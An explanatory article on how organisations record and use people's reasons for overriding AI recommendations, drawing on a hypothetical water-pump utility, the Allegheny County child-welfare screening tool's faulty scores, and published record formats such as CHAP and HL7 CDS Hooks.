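# Recording why people override AI recommendations, and how the records are used to correct the system

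## What is an override, and who needs a record of it?

Many AI systems make recommendations, and a person decides what to do with them. A recommendation is a score, ranking, proposed action or draft that the person may accept, change or reject. For example, a hospital system shows a doctor a warning that two drugs interact, a credit model assigns a borrower a risk grade, or a language model drafts a reply to a complaint. An override is the person's decision to change or reject a recommendation.

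Overrides are common. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. The European Union's AI Act also requires that people be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" the output of a high-risk system (quoted in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, 2025).

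An override record is what an organisation stores about one override. The override log is the whole collection of these records, ideally alongside records of accepted recommendations. Software can usually store the recommendation and the final action automatically, but at first only the person who overrode the recommendation knows why the two differ. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, write that this reason, if it is kept at all, tends to end up in application code, chat threads, ticket comments and "tribal memory".

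### An invented example: the pump

A hypothetical water utility runs an AI system that uses sensor data from its pumps (vibration, temperature, hours run) to estimate each pump's chance of failing within 30 days. When the chance is high, the system recommends taking the pump out of service. In one year it makes 200 such recommendations, and the operators override 60 of them.

One of the 60 is about a pump whose vibration reading has jumped. The operator on shift knows that a maintenance crew refitted the sensor last week and that it has read high ever since. The system's inputs don't include the refit. The operator rejects the recommendation and leaves the pump running.

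The operator here has operational knowledge, meaning knowledge about the case or the workplace that is not in the system's inputs. Singh and colleagues give a medical equivalent in which a patient tells her doctor that she has stopped taking tablets her chart still lists. Such knowledge can be true and still not settle the matter, since a pump with a badly fitted sensor may also have a worn bearing.

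### Accepting, changing and rejecting

Acceptance means acting on a recommendation unchanged, whether or not the person examined it. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, use three imagined clinicians to show why that qualification matters. All three receive a recommendation to start a heart-failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a class of drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. An early-career clinician also accepts, but she accepts 95% of the system's recommendations. A nurse practitioner knows that the guidelines favour the drug but has never started a patient on it by himself, and he refers the patient to a cardiologist.

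A log of these events without reasons would show two acceptances and one override. Only the internist's entry gives much information about whether the drug suits the patient, so it would be misleading to count the entries as two judgments for the drug and one against. The nurse practitioner overrode the recommendation but did not dispute it.

An override can be a rejection or a modification. The pump operator rejected the recommendation. A colleague might have modified it by taking the pump out of service three days later, after a period of heavy demand. Singh and colleagues define a modification as a "different but related action", which leaves open how closely related the action must be. The distinction is still worth keeping because a modification shows what the person chose instead, which a rejection alone does not.

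Overrides are harder to identify when the AI has drafted text. Shahid and colleagues, at the company Brightbeam AI, have written a draft standard for recording work that people share with AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Their format has an optional flag for whether the reviewer only refined how the AI's decision was expressed or replaced it with a different decision. Without the flag, records of the two have the same structure. They call for different repairs, because frequent refinements suggest that the system reaches the right decision but expresses it badly, while frequent replacements suggest that its decisions are wrong.

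Their own sample record shows that the flag can be hard to set. A reviewer makes a reply about a damaged order warmer and adds a sentence telling the customer that a request for a goodwill credit has gone in. The sample marks this as the same decision, better expressed, though a finance department might well call it a new one.

The meaning of "override" varies between schemes. CHAP uses the word only when a person approves an altered version, and records outright rejection as a separate event. Singh and colleagues count both as overrides. Two organisations with the same override rate may therefore respond to recommendations quite differently, and the rate means little unless the reader knows which events it counts. The water utility's 60 overrides include both changes and rejections. CHAP also has separate entries for abstention, where a person declares that the decision is not theirs to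 make, and escalation, where the case goes to somebody else. Neither is an override, and a log that records them as overrides, or as no response, will mislead later readers.

### Correcting the data or setting aside the result

Banking rules also distinguish input overrides, which change the data a system receives, from output overrides, which change or set aside its result. This distinction is useful well outside banking. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) allow staff to make both kinds of override in the rating process. They apply to models that estimate the probability that a borrower defaults (PD) and the loss that follows (LGD). The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) has banks monitor cases in which staff exclude a variable, as well as those in which they alter one.

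A person can contribute to a rating without overriding the model. Some models include a qualitative variable, such as an analyst's view of how well a firm is managed, and the analyst who fills it in is only supplying an input the model needs.

The pump operator could have overridden either the input or the output. To override the input, the operator would correct the vibration figure or exclude the sensor, then let the system estimate again. The system would still use temperature and running hours, and might still recommend removal. Overriding the output sets aside the faulty reading along with any other data that might point to a failure.

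Input overrides are easy to miss. If the operator corrects the reading and then follows the new recommendation, the log shows only an acceptance unless somebody has also logged the change of data. Model updates also affect the two kinds of override differently. In a published answer to a bank's question, EBA explains that a corrected input remains usable as long as the updated model still relies on it, whereas an overridden grade may lose its meaning once the bank has redrawn its grades.

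### What "calibration" means

Using overrides to "calibrate" a system can mean several things. In the strict sense, calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 100 women to whom a model assigns a 30% risk of cancer, among whom about 30 malignancies should be expected. If doctors find only 15, the model is miscalibrated at that level, and recalibration means adjusting its output so that similar women receive a figure near 15%. Banks use the word in much the same way, except that the EBA's guidelines use the long-run average default rate as the benchmark.

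A model can be badly calibrated and still rank people in the right order, an ability statisticians call discrimination. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the usual measure of discrimination. But even a woman at extremely high risk would then get a probability so low that advanced surgery would not be recommended.

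Changing a threshold is a different operation. The decision threshold is the probability at which a prediction turns into a recommendation, and moving it leaves every probability where it was. Wynants and colleagues show that for a calibrated model the best threshold depends on what the errors cost:

*threshold = C / (C + B)*

C is the cost of intervening unnecessarily, and B is the benefit of intervening when it was needed. The formula assumes that correctly leaving someone alone has zero cost. For ADNEX they put C at 5 and B at 80, measured in severe illness and death per 100 patients, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. At that threshold the model flagged 98% of the women with cancer in their data and cleared 61% of those without. At a threshold of 50%, the same model with the same probabilities flagged 76% and cleared 90%. Clinicians also disagree on the costs. Van Calster and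 colleagues report that discussions in different countries produced acceptable thresholds from 5% to 40%.

An operator who keeps a pump running because a shutdown in August would leave a town short of water is disputing the threshold, and may fully believe the predicted chance of failure. The operator with the refitted sensor is disputing an input. A single case of either kind would not justify recalibrating the model.

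The utility could make changes other than calibration. It could add a rule that the system withholds any recommendation that depends on a newly refitted sensor until a technician has checked the sensor. Or it could leave the software alone and change its guidance so that operators look at the maintenance log before acting on a vibration warning.

Loose use of the word "calibrated" blurs these distinctions. *A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy*, a paper on screening for an eye disease, reports results at thresholds of 10%, 20% and 40% and presents them as showing how the model can be "calibrated for different clinical objectives", although only the threshold changes. Researchers who study automation also write of calibrated reliance, meaning that people trust a system about as much as its performance deserves. Engineers calibrate instruments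 by comparing their readings with a known standard. In the pump example, this last sense may matter most, because a technician who checked the vibration sensor and corrected for its error would remove the operator's objection without any change to the model.

The confusion has practical consequences. CBUAE's *Input and Output Overrides*, a rule from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires institutions to recalibrate or replace a model if staff override it frequently and materially. Frequent overrides are a reason to investigate, but they can result from wrong probabilities, a threshold that staff find unreasonable, or a broken data feed. Recalibration in the strict sense fixes only the probabilities.

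### Who needs the record

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into layers that are a decent guide to who will want an override record. In real time, a person corrects individual outputs. At the systemic level, developers monitor aggregate behaviour and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Compliance staff enforce regulations and contracts. These layers include the person who overrode, the team that maintains the model, and the auditor or regulator, but they have no separate place for the person affected by the decision.

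The maintenance team needs to know the causes of overrides, and it needs enough cases to see a pattern. CBUAE expects development and validation teams to work out why staff override a model and whether weaknesses in the model are the cause. To do that, the team has to know what data the system had at the time, what the person did instead, and how the case turned out. It also needs records of accepted recommendations, to tell whether pumps with refitted sensors are over-represented among the overrides or simply common. One entry about one sensor shows little, but several would prompt someone to check how the crew fits sensors. Even with enough cases, the team cannot assume that the operators' choices were correct. Shahid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed, or may just be following local practice.

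An auditor often wants to reconstruct a single decision, perhaps years old. Shahid and colleagues propose testing a deployment with questions that suit this purpose, such as what changed, who changed it, why, and under which policy. They also ask whether an authorised outsider can verify that nobody has quietly altered the log, which a maintenance team would seldom think to ask. The auditor is interested in the staff as well as the model. According to a passage that a bank quoted in a question to the European Banking Authority, EU banking law requires banks to analyse how loans performed after a particular person overrode their ratings.

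The person affected by a decision also needs a record of the override, but is easily forgotten. Shahid and colleagues list auditors, operators, reviewers and model owners as the people who should be able to get answers from the log. Gaube and colleagues' template mentions people affected by the system, but groups them with the operators, under questions about skills, authority and responsibilities. If a bank officer lowers a borrower's rating by hand, the borrower needs to know that a person intervened, why, and whom she can ask to look again. A statistical summary of overrides won't tell her this. If the reason is a supposed fact about her, such as a missed payment that was really somebody else's, she may be the only one who can spot the mistake. Her access has to be limited, since the same entry may contain confidential material about other people, but she can't contest a reason that only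 the bank's modellers can understand.

The person who overrode the system needs the record sooner than anyone. When the pump operator's shift ends, the sensor still reads high, and the system may well repeat its recommendation to a colleague who has never heard about the refit. Operators also need to learn how their overrides turned out. Gaube and colleagues count feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret warning signs correctly, and an operator who never hears what happened to the pump cannot know whether the sensor was the only problem. If the pump fails two weeks later, the record is the operator's best evidence of what they knew at the time. A manager could also use it to count how often that operator had been wrong, and the operator filling it in is likely to realise this.

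## What is lost when nobody records why?

If the water utility stores only what the system recommended and what the operator did, it can still count overrides and check later which pumps failed. But it can't tell whether an operator left a pump in service because its sensor was badly fitted or because nobody was free to remove the pump. The log shows both as rejected recommendations, though they need different fixes.

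### Five causes of an override

Singh and colleagues sort clinicians' overrides by cause, and for each cause they propose a different change.

Sometimes the clinician has information that the system lacks, as with the patient who has stopped taking her tablets. The refitted pump sensor is a similar case. The remedy is to add that kind of information to the system's inputs. In other cases the clinician has the same information as the system but disagrees about what to do. Singh and colleagues give the example of an experienced internist who rejects the heart-failure drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6, which is high. They treat this override as direct evidence about the recommendation, so it should change how the system ranks treatments.

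A clinician may also agree with the recommendation but be unable to act on it, perhaps because there is no time to counsel the patient during the visit. Singh and colleagues would exclude such cases from the system's training data, though they add that a high rate of them points to a problem with how the work is organised. Local protocol can also prevent clinicians from acting. If a clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off on certain drugs, the system has to account for that rule, or it will keep making recommendations that staff can't follow.

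Lastly, a clinician may lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation, like the nurse practitioner who had never started a patient on the drug. In that case the recommendation should stay the same, and the clinician should get help, such as a checklist of contraindications or a dosing schedule. If the system treated his referral as a medical objection, it would learn to stop recommending a good drug.

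The scheme is a proposal that grew out of work at a single deployment. Singh and colleagues write that validation is still under way and that the categories may overlap in practice. They don't expect clinicians to label their own overrides. Their software would infer the cause from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides and how colleagues responded to similar recommendations, and would use the inferred causes in a method for learning from overrides. When clinicians do enter a reason on screen, Singh and colleagues call it a "direct if noisy label".

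This kind of inference would be difficult with the pumps, and asking the operator is much easier. Operators leave the pump running both when a sensor has been refitted and when a crew is missing, and the same operator may meet both situations in one week.

### What the reasons change in the pump example

Suppose that the utility follows the 60 overridden pumps for 30 days and, for simplicity, that all of them stay in service. The system gave them an average failure risk of 30%, so about 18 should fail, but only 11 (18%) do. An engineer who has only these figures will probably conclude that the model is too pessimistic, and may recalibrate it so that a predicted risk of 30% becomes 18%.

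Now suppose that the operators recorded their reasons, and that the average predicted risk was about 30% for each reason.

| Recorded reason | Overrides | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor recently refitted | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| No crew available | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| Pump looks healthy | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| All overrides | 60 | 11 | 18% |

Of the 30 pumps without refitted sensors, 10 failed (33%), which is close to what the model predicted. The whole shortfall comes from pumps whose refitted sensors read too high, so the right fix is to correct the sensor data.

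Lowering every score would damage a sound model. Pumps with good sensors would get an average risk of 18%, although a third of them fail, and some would drop below the threshold for recommending removal. Pumps with refitted sensors would also average 18%, still about six times their actual failure rate.

The reasons also help people who don't work on the model. Operators who wrote "no crew available" had not disputed the recommendation, and seven of those pumps failed while waiting for a crew. Whoever sets the budget should hear about these failures, because they are a reason to hire more maintenance staff. The entries marked "pump looks healthy" are harder to use. Three of those 12 pumps failed, slightly fewer than the model predicted, but with so few pumps the difference could easily be luck.

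All these numbers are invented. Ten failures among 30 pumps would be consistent with a true rate of about 19% to 51%, so a real utility would want more cases before it concluded that the model was sound. It would also need some confidence that operators who chose "sensor recently refitted" had checked. The 60 pumps are not a representative sample of the 200, because operators chose which recommendations to override.

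### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people call a hotline to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, and staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, or referral, for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which uses county records to score each referral from 1 to 20. The original version combined two models. One predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home, and the other whether somebody would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral. If a child's removal score reached 18, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", though staff could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

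After launch, the county discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some inputs, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff behave when a score is wrong. They recalculated the score each referral should have received and compared it with the score staff saw. They left out referrals without a score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

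Staff screened in 66% of the referrals that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among referrals displayed with a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. There was no such clear difference when scores were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

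The investigations suggest that staff were often right to depart from the low scores. In the same 11 to 15 band, investigators accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared with 15% of the others. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), investigators cannot see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly. The comparison leaves out all the families that staff screened out, because nobody investigated them.

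It is less clear that staff noticed the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff still had the call and the county's records, which contained the correct history, and conclude that staff corrected for the faulty scores in some cases. But a screener who read the file and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern.

There is some evidence for both readings. After the launch, staff screened in 71% of the referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, up from 58% before, so they were not ignoring the tool entirely. But part of that rise may come from the need for a supervisor's approval. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned, includes a survey in which three screeners said they had formed their recommendation before they ran the score. Wildeman (2026), in *How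 Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in the middle. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, many of the decisions in the 11 to 15 band had little to do with the score.

Recorded reasons could have helped to settle this. "Score looks too low, family has three earlier cases" describes an error that a worker caught, while "decided on the caller's account" suggests that the score played no part. The difference matters if staff are expected to act as a safeguard, because people who don't use a score may make good decisions, but they aren't checking the tool and are unlikely to report that it is broken.

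### What the county could have learned, and when

Allegheny County did collect reasons for some overrides. A supervisor had to give a written justification to screen out a "mandatory" referral, and the county's Department of Human Services says it documented and reviewed these overrides. Low scores had no matching default until November 2018. Yet staff departed most strongly from faulty scores when they screened in referrals that had scored too low, and the override rule did not require anyone to explain those decisions.

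Some staff doubted the scores early on. In Hornby Zeller Associates' survey of 18 screeners, about six months after the launch, 72% said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. Half of the 18 told a supervisor when this happened, and one contacted the technology staff. Nobody has shown that these complaints were about the false zeros. The tool had also had trouble with duplicate and missing identity numbers, which the county fixed in November 2016, and some screeners objected that it ignored a family's recent progress. But if screeners had attached each complaint to its referral, an analyst could have started, within months of the launch, to compare the tool's inputs for those referrals with the county's records.

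The reasons alone would not have identified the broken query, because the tool displayed a score without the inputs behind it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that staff might have spotted the fault if they had seen the inputs, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which Allegheny's screeners had so little information about the tool that they made a collaborative game of learning how it worked. The most a screener could have written was probably something like "too low for this history", but an analyst with twenty such entries would still have known where to look.

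Recorded reasons would also have distinguished overrides caused by the fault from those with other causes. Staff screened in only about 61% of the "mandatory" referrals over the life of the first version. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes this partly to older children, whose referrals often contained allegations that did not seem like abuse or neglect to screeners. The tool scored these children as high-risk because of their long histories, and hospital data confirmed that they faced a raised risk of serious injury. The county suggested finding them services outside the child-protection system, which is a separate task from repairing the database.

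In late 2017, the hotline ran short of staff while calls increased. Screeners began to sort referrals by apparent seriousness before they ran the score. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high-risk scores. In a log without reasons or times, such a case could look as if a screener had rejected a high score, when nobody had yet seen the score. The county had no monitoring that would have caught the problem, and front-line managers did not report it. The county says it was lucky to find out. It gave the screeners extra support and added a way to track how long each referral waited.

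By 2019 the county was considering stronger measures to make staff agree with very high and very low scores. Such measures might be sensible if the low rate of agreement came from stubbornness, but while the queries were returning zeros, they would have pressured staff to follow scores they had good reason to reject.

### Why the reasons are hard to recover later

An organisation that finds a fault can go back and ask people why they overrode the system, but their answers may be unreliable. Before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that they needed 25 to 35 minutes on average to gather and write up the information on one referral, so a screener could handle a dozen in a shift. A year later, a screener asked about one of them would probably have to read the file and work out what they must have been thinking. They might also know by then how the case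 had ended, and it is easy to remember having had doubts about something that later went wrong.

Some of the people who overrode the recommendations will have left. Fewer than half of the screeners surveyed in early 2017 had been in the job for three years, and the county lists turnover among the causes of its staff shortage later that year.

The data also change as a case develops. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the person identified as the perpetrator may change, which alters the inputs even when no software has failed. The county's research data consisted of completed records, with no snapshot of what staff had entered by the time of the call. A reviewer who opens an old case may therefore see information that was not available to the screener or the tool. The researchers could calculate correct scores for referrals from before the launch, but they could not reproduce the fault to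 find out what wrong scores it would have produced. The county had also stored too few of the intermediate calculations, so its staff spent a long time tracing each suspected error.

Even if someone remembers exactly why they overrode a recommendation, their reason may apply to a version of the system that is no longer in use. The second version of the AFST replaced the first in November 2018. It no longer predicted repeat reports, it dropped public-benefits data and most behavioural-health records, and it added birth records. At the screeners' request, it also included the current allegation, which the first version had left out. The objection that the score ignored what the caller had said, which was fair in 2017, was therefore no longer correct by 2019.

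The tool's labels have also changed meaning. When the second version launched, the low-risk default applied to scores under 11 if every child in the referral was at least 12 years old. By April 2024, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), it covered scores up to 12 if every child was at least seven, and supervisors were regularly overriding the defaults. A supervisor who recalls overriding "a low-risk case" could mean a family with a nine-year-old, which the earlier rule would not have labelled low-risk.

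## What should an override record contain?

Staff forget why they overrode a recommendation, and the data behind it can change within days, so most of an override record has to be made at the time of the override. The table shows two invented records of the override on the pump with the refitted sensor.

| | Poor record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator saw | Pump 14, high risk | Pump 14, 38% chance of failure within 30 days. Vibration 7.4 mm/s, temperature and running hours normal. Vibration displayed as the main cause. Model version 2.3. 10 March, 02:15 |
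| What the operator did | Rejected | Rejected removal, left the pump running at normal load |
| Why | "Sensor issue" | Code: sensor recently refitted. "Crew refitted the vibration sensor on 3 March (work order 5120). Reading jumped from 2.6 to 7.4 that day and has stayed there." |
| How to check | Blank | Measure the vibration with a handheld meter |
| What the operator expects | Blank | Handheld reading below 3 mm/s, by 12 March |
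| Who decided, and by what authority | Night shift | Shift operator, staff number 208. Pump procedure, version 4, lets operators postpone a removal for 72 hours |
| Scope | Blank | This pump's vibration reading only, until a technician checks the sensor, and no later than 12 March |
| Outcome | Blank | Handheld reading, due 12 March. Condition of pump 14 on 9 April |

The poor record is enough for counting overrides, but "sensor issue" could mean that the sensor reads high, reads low or has failed. An engineer who found the entry in June would have to track down whoever was on the night shift to find out which. In the good record, the operator typed only the reason, the check, the expectation and the scope, and software could have supplied nearly all the rest.

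### What the person saw

An override record should contain the inputs, model version, output, stated confidence and explanation, so that an engineer can reproduce the recommendation and a reviewer can judge the operator by what was on the screen at the time of the override, not by what was learned later.

What a person saw can differ from what the system produced. *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the health-data standards body HL7, lets outside services send advice to a hospital's record system as "cards". The hospital's software doesn't have to display a card, so a stored card doesn't prove that a doctor read it. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a similar problem in hiring, where a recruiter may work from an AI summary of an interview and never see what the summary left out. A record of the recruiter's decision should therefore include both the summary and a link to the interview.

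In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU-hosted forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could still show, six months after a clinician's override, what the clinician saw and whether it was possible to intervene. Royce Priem points out in a reply that these facts can be recorded only at the time, because nobody can reconstruct them from documents written later. Neither gives data on how many organisations can show these facts, but the point about timing is sound. If the utility's software had already begun to shut pump 14 down when the operator objected, only a record made at that moment would show that.

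An override record should include the model version alongside the model's stated confidence. Shahid and colleagues treat confidence as a self-reported number and don't claim that the same figure means the same thing in two different models. After a recalibration, the same sensor data that gave a confidence of 38% in March might give 25%.

### What the person did

An override record should state what the person did instead of following the recommendation. An operator who rejects a recommendation about a pump might leave the pump at full load, reduce the load or send someone to inspect it, and each choice carries a different risk. Where the recommendation includes a quantity, the record should also give the size and direction of the change. Singh and colleagues would store a changed prescription as drug, dose, route and frequency, because a modification shows roughly how far off the recommendation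 was and in which direction to correct it. If doctors keep halving a recommended dose, it is probably too high, but a log containing only the word "modified" wouldn't show whether it was too high or too low.

People can also do more than accept or reject a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues list further options for air traffic controllers, including checking with a pilot or supervisor, temporarily switching off some AI functions, and escalating to technical support. A controller who checks with a pilot before accepting a recommendation has responded differently from one who just clicks "accept", even though the final action is the same.

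The opposite mistake is to log too much as an override. CDS Hooks software can report a card as "overridden" when a doctor only viewed and dismissed it, according to *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion* (2020), a discussion on a forum for users of the standard. A doctor who closes a pop-up to see the screen behind it is then recorded the same way as one who considered the advice and refused it.

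### Why, and how somebody else could check

Reason codes make overrides easy to count, and free text captures details the codes don't cover. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) propose codes for hospitals, with 28 categories in six broad groups. One group covers advice that doesn't apply to the patient, and another covers advice that isn't convenient or feasible. They suggest short on-screen wording for each category, such as "Already performed" or "Not enough time".

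They want the wording to be specific, brief, unambiguous and suited to the reader. Some options contain a blank, as in "Contraindication: ____", for which the software developer lists the likely answers before launch so that the doctor only has to pick one. They also found that two American health systems used "Inaccurate allergy" and "Allergy is erroneous" for the same thing, so they propose standardising the 28 underlying categories and letting each hospital adapt the wording.

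Some of the override reasons that Boxwala and colleagues give as examples are less useful than others. "Disagree" adds almost nothing to the fact that the doctor overrode the advice. "Benefits outweigh risks" is vague by itself, but they point out that a hospital may want to adjust an alert's threshold if doctors keep choosing that reason when they prescribe high-dose opioids after surgery. They interviewed only four outside experts about the wording, and trials in working hospitals are still to come.

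A code can't express the operational knowledge behind an override, so the record should state the fact, where the person learned it, and how a stranger could confirm it. An engineer can use "Work order 5120" to confirm that the crew refitted the sensor, and the handheld meter to check whether it reads high. The doctor whose patient has stopped taking her tablets could write "patient told me today", and a colleague could check with the pharmacy for missed refills. These checks are useful because people's stated reasons are sometimes wrong or incomplete.

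In the forum discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki goes further and asks for the record to include the alternatives the person considered and what remained uncertain. That would be sensible for a decision to operate on a patient, but excessive for a decision about a vibration sensor.

### What the person expects, and by when

A reason is much easier to test when the person also writes down what should happen if it is correct. The obvious prediction for pump 14, that it won't fail within 30 days, is a weak test. The model gave the pump a 38% chance of failing, so it would survive 62% of the time even if the operator were wrong about the sensor.

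The handheld reading is a better test. The meter should show less than 3 mm/s if the sensor is at fault, and about 7 mm/s if the pump really is vibrating. The result would also be available within two days, early enough to remove the pump if the operator was wrong. The date matters because it tells somebody when to check the result.

### Who decided, and under what authority

If an override needs someone else's approval, the record should name both the person who made it and the person who approved it. It should also identify the rule that allowed the decision and the version of that rule. Shahid and colleagues imagine a regulator inspecting a wealth-management firm and examining advice from an adviser who has since left. Each of her approvals cites the version of the firm's advice policy that applied that day, so the regulator doesn't judge an old decision by a newer rule.

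In the pump example, a reviewer needs to know whether the shift operator was allowed to leave the pump running without asking a supervisor. Version 4 of the invented procedure allows a delay of 72 hours. If version 5 later cuts this to 24, a reviewer without the version number might conclude that the operator had broken the rules. Job roles change too, so the record should store the operator's role that night as well as the staff number. Banks and organisations covered by AI laws may have further duties to document who approved what.

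### One case or a standing exception

An override can apply to one recommendation or to every similar recommendation from then on. If an operator tells the system to ignore vibration on pump 14 and nobody reverses the instruction, the system will also ignore vibration from a bearing that wears out later. An override that covers future recommendations therefore needs an expiry date, or an event that ends it, such as a technician's check of the sensor. Some of Boxwala and colleagues' override reasons indicate when the override should end, including "Awaiting lab results" and "Remind me in 2 days".

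An example from Shahid and colleagues shows how easily one answer can become a rule. An employee asks a company chatbot whether adoptive parents get the same leave as biological parents. The chatbot can't find the answer in the policy, so it sends the question to human resources, where someone taps "yes-same" in thirty seconds. The software then stores the reply and gives it to every later employee who asks. The example presents this as saving time, and it may well, but the stored answer has no expiry date, and nothing in the example records whether the person who gave it had authority to settle the policy.

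### How the case turned out

The last field connects the override to its result, which may arrive months later. Singh and colleagues ask for a lasting link between each recommendation and the patient's later history, so that software can add results as they become available. For the pump, a stable pump number and two dates would be enough.

The field needs a value for "unknown" that is separate from "no failure". Singh and colleagues warn that patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and their results then disappear from the data. If the utility replaced pump 14 on 20 March for an unrelated reason, nobody would learn whether it would have lasted until 9 April. Recording "no failure" would then make the operator's judgment look better than the evidence supports.

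### Why the log needs acceptances

The utility can calculate that people overrode 30% of recommendations only because it knows the system made 200 recommendations in total, in addition to the 60 overrides. The accepted recommendations are also the only comparison group for the overridden ones.

Operators gave a refitted sensor as the reason for 30 of the overrides. The override records alone don't show whether operators overrode recommendations about refitted sensors more often than others. If 10 of the 140 accepted recommendations also involved refitted sensors, operators overrode 30 of the 40 recommendations about refitted sensors (75%) and 30 of the 160 others (19%), so the refits clearly matter to them. If 70 of the accepted recommendations involved refitted sensors, operators overrode 30% of both groups, and somebody should ask why they accepted the other 70 recommendations about refitted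 sensors.

This comparison works only if the utility knows which accepted recommendations involved a refit. Nobody types a reason when accepting, so the information has to come from the maintenance log.

A record of an accepted suggestion can also leave out the doctor's later decision. Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, pointed out that CDS Hooks reports only which suggestion a doctor accepted. If the doctor accepts a broad category of illness and then chooses a specific diagnosis within it, the service that made the suggestion doesn't receive the diagnosis. Strickland proposed adding an optional field for this follow-up choice.

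The utility should also keep the scores that led to no recommendation. An operator who removes a pump that the system rated safe has disagreed with the system, as Allegheny's screeners did when they investigated families with low scores. A log of recommendations alone would not record that disagreement.

### Three published designs

Singh and colleagues define the record of one interaction as

*I = (s, r, δ, a, k, c, o)*

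Here *s* is the patient's condition as represented in the system, *r* is the recommendation, and *δ* is the clinician's response, which can be accept, modify or reject. The action taken is *a*, the clinician is *k*, and *c* is the organisational context, chiefly how the clinic gets paid. The outcome, *o*, is observed later, for example as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital admission within 90 days. Singh and colleagues call this the minimum for a system meant to learn from overrides.

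The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) creates a shared workspace in which people and AI agents appear as named participants, and it records each accepted message in a log that can only be added to. In its more secure versions, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's content. Changing the content changes the code, so a reader can detect tampering. When a reviewer approves an altered version of an agent's work, CHAP creates an override record with the original's hash, a structured list of the changes, the resulting text and the reviewer's reason. Shahid and colleagues write that CHAP still needs trials across different sectors.

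The third design is simpler. HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, part of a draft for the next version of CDS Hooks, specifies the message a hospital's software sends back after a doctor responds to a card.

| Field | Singh and colleagues | Shahid and colleagues (CHAP) | HL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | Patient's condition and recommendation | Hash of the original draft, which can cite its sources | Identifier of the card |
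| Model version and confidence | No field | Stored outside the override record | No field |
| What the person did | Response and action taken | Each change, the final text, and the "intent preserved" flag | Accepted or overridden, and which suggestions the doctor accepted |
| Why | No field | Free-text reason, tags, policy references | Optional code, comment or both |
| Expected result | No field | No field | No field |
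| Who, and by what authority | Clinician and organisational context | Reviewer and policy references, with optional signature and credentials | No field, but the original request can identify the user |
| Scope and expiry | No field | No field | No field |
| Later outcome | Yes | No field | No field |

Singh and colleagues' record has a field for the outcome but none for the reason, because their software infers the cause of an override. CHAP records the reason but not the outcome. An analyst needs both to find out whether overrides made for a particular reason tend to turn out well. The two designs are compatible, and an organisation could attach an outcome to CHAP's identifier for the item under review.

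The "outcome" field in HL7's format records whether the doctor accepted or overrode the recommendation, not what happened to the patient. Renaming the field before combining it with a log of patients' results would avoid confusing the two.

None of the three has a field for the expected result or an expiry date. Shahid and colleagues deliberately leave out periods of validity so that each industry can add its own. For the pump utility, much of the record's value would come from those two fields, because they bring a technician to the sensor by 12 March.

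### When the AI has written a draft or a plan

Rejecting a risk score is a single decision, but an editor correcting an AI agent's draft may make a dozen decisions and leave most of the text alone, so the record has to show which parts changed. CHAP does this with JSON Patch, a standard format that lists each change as an operation (such as "add" or "replace"), a location in the document and the new content.

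An override record should give a reason for each change of substance, but reviewers should be able to fix the wording without comment. CHAP's sample record doesn't quite do this. In it, a reviewer makes a reply about a damaged order warmer and mentions a goodwill credit, giving one reason for both changes, that the tone was too procedural for a customer of eight years who had suffered repeated failures. This explains the warmer tone, but the record includes little more than a tag to explain the credit, which costs money.

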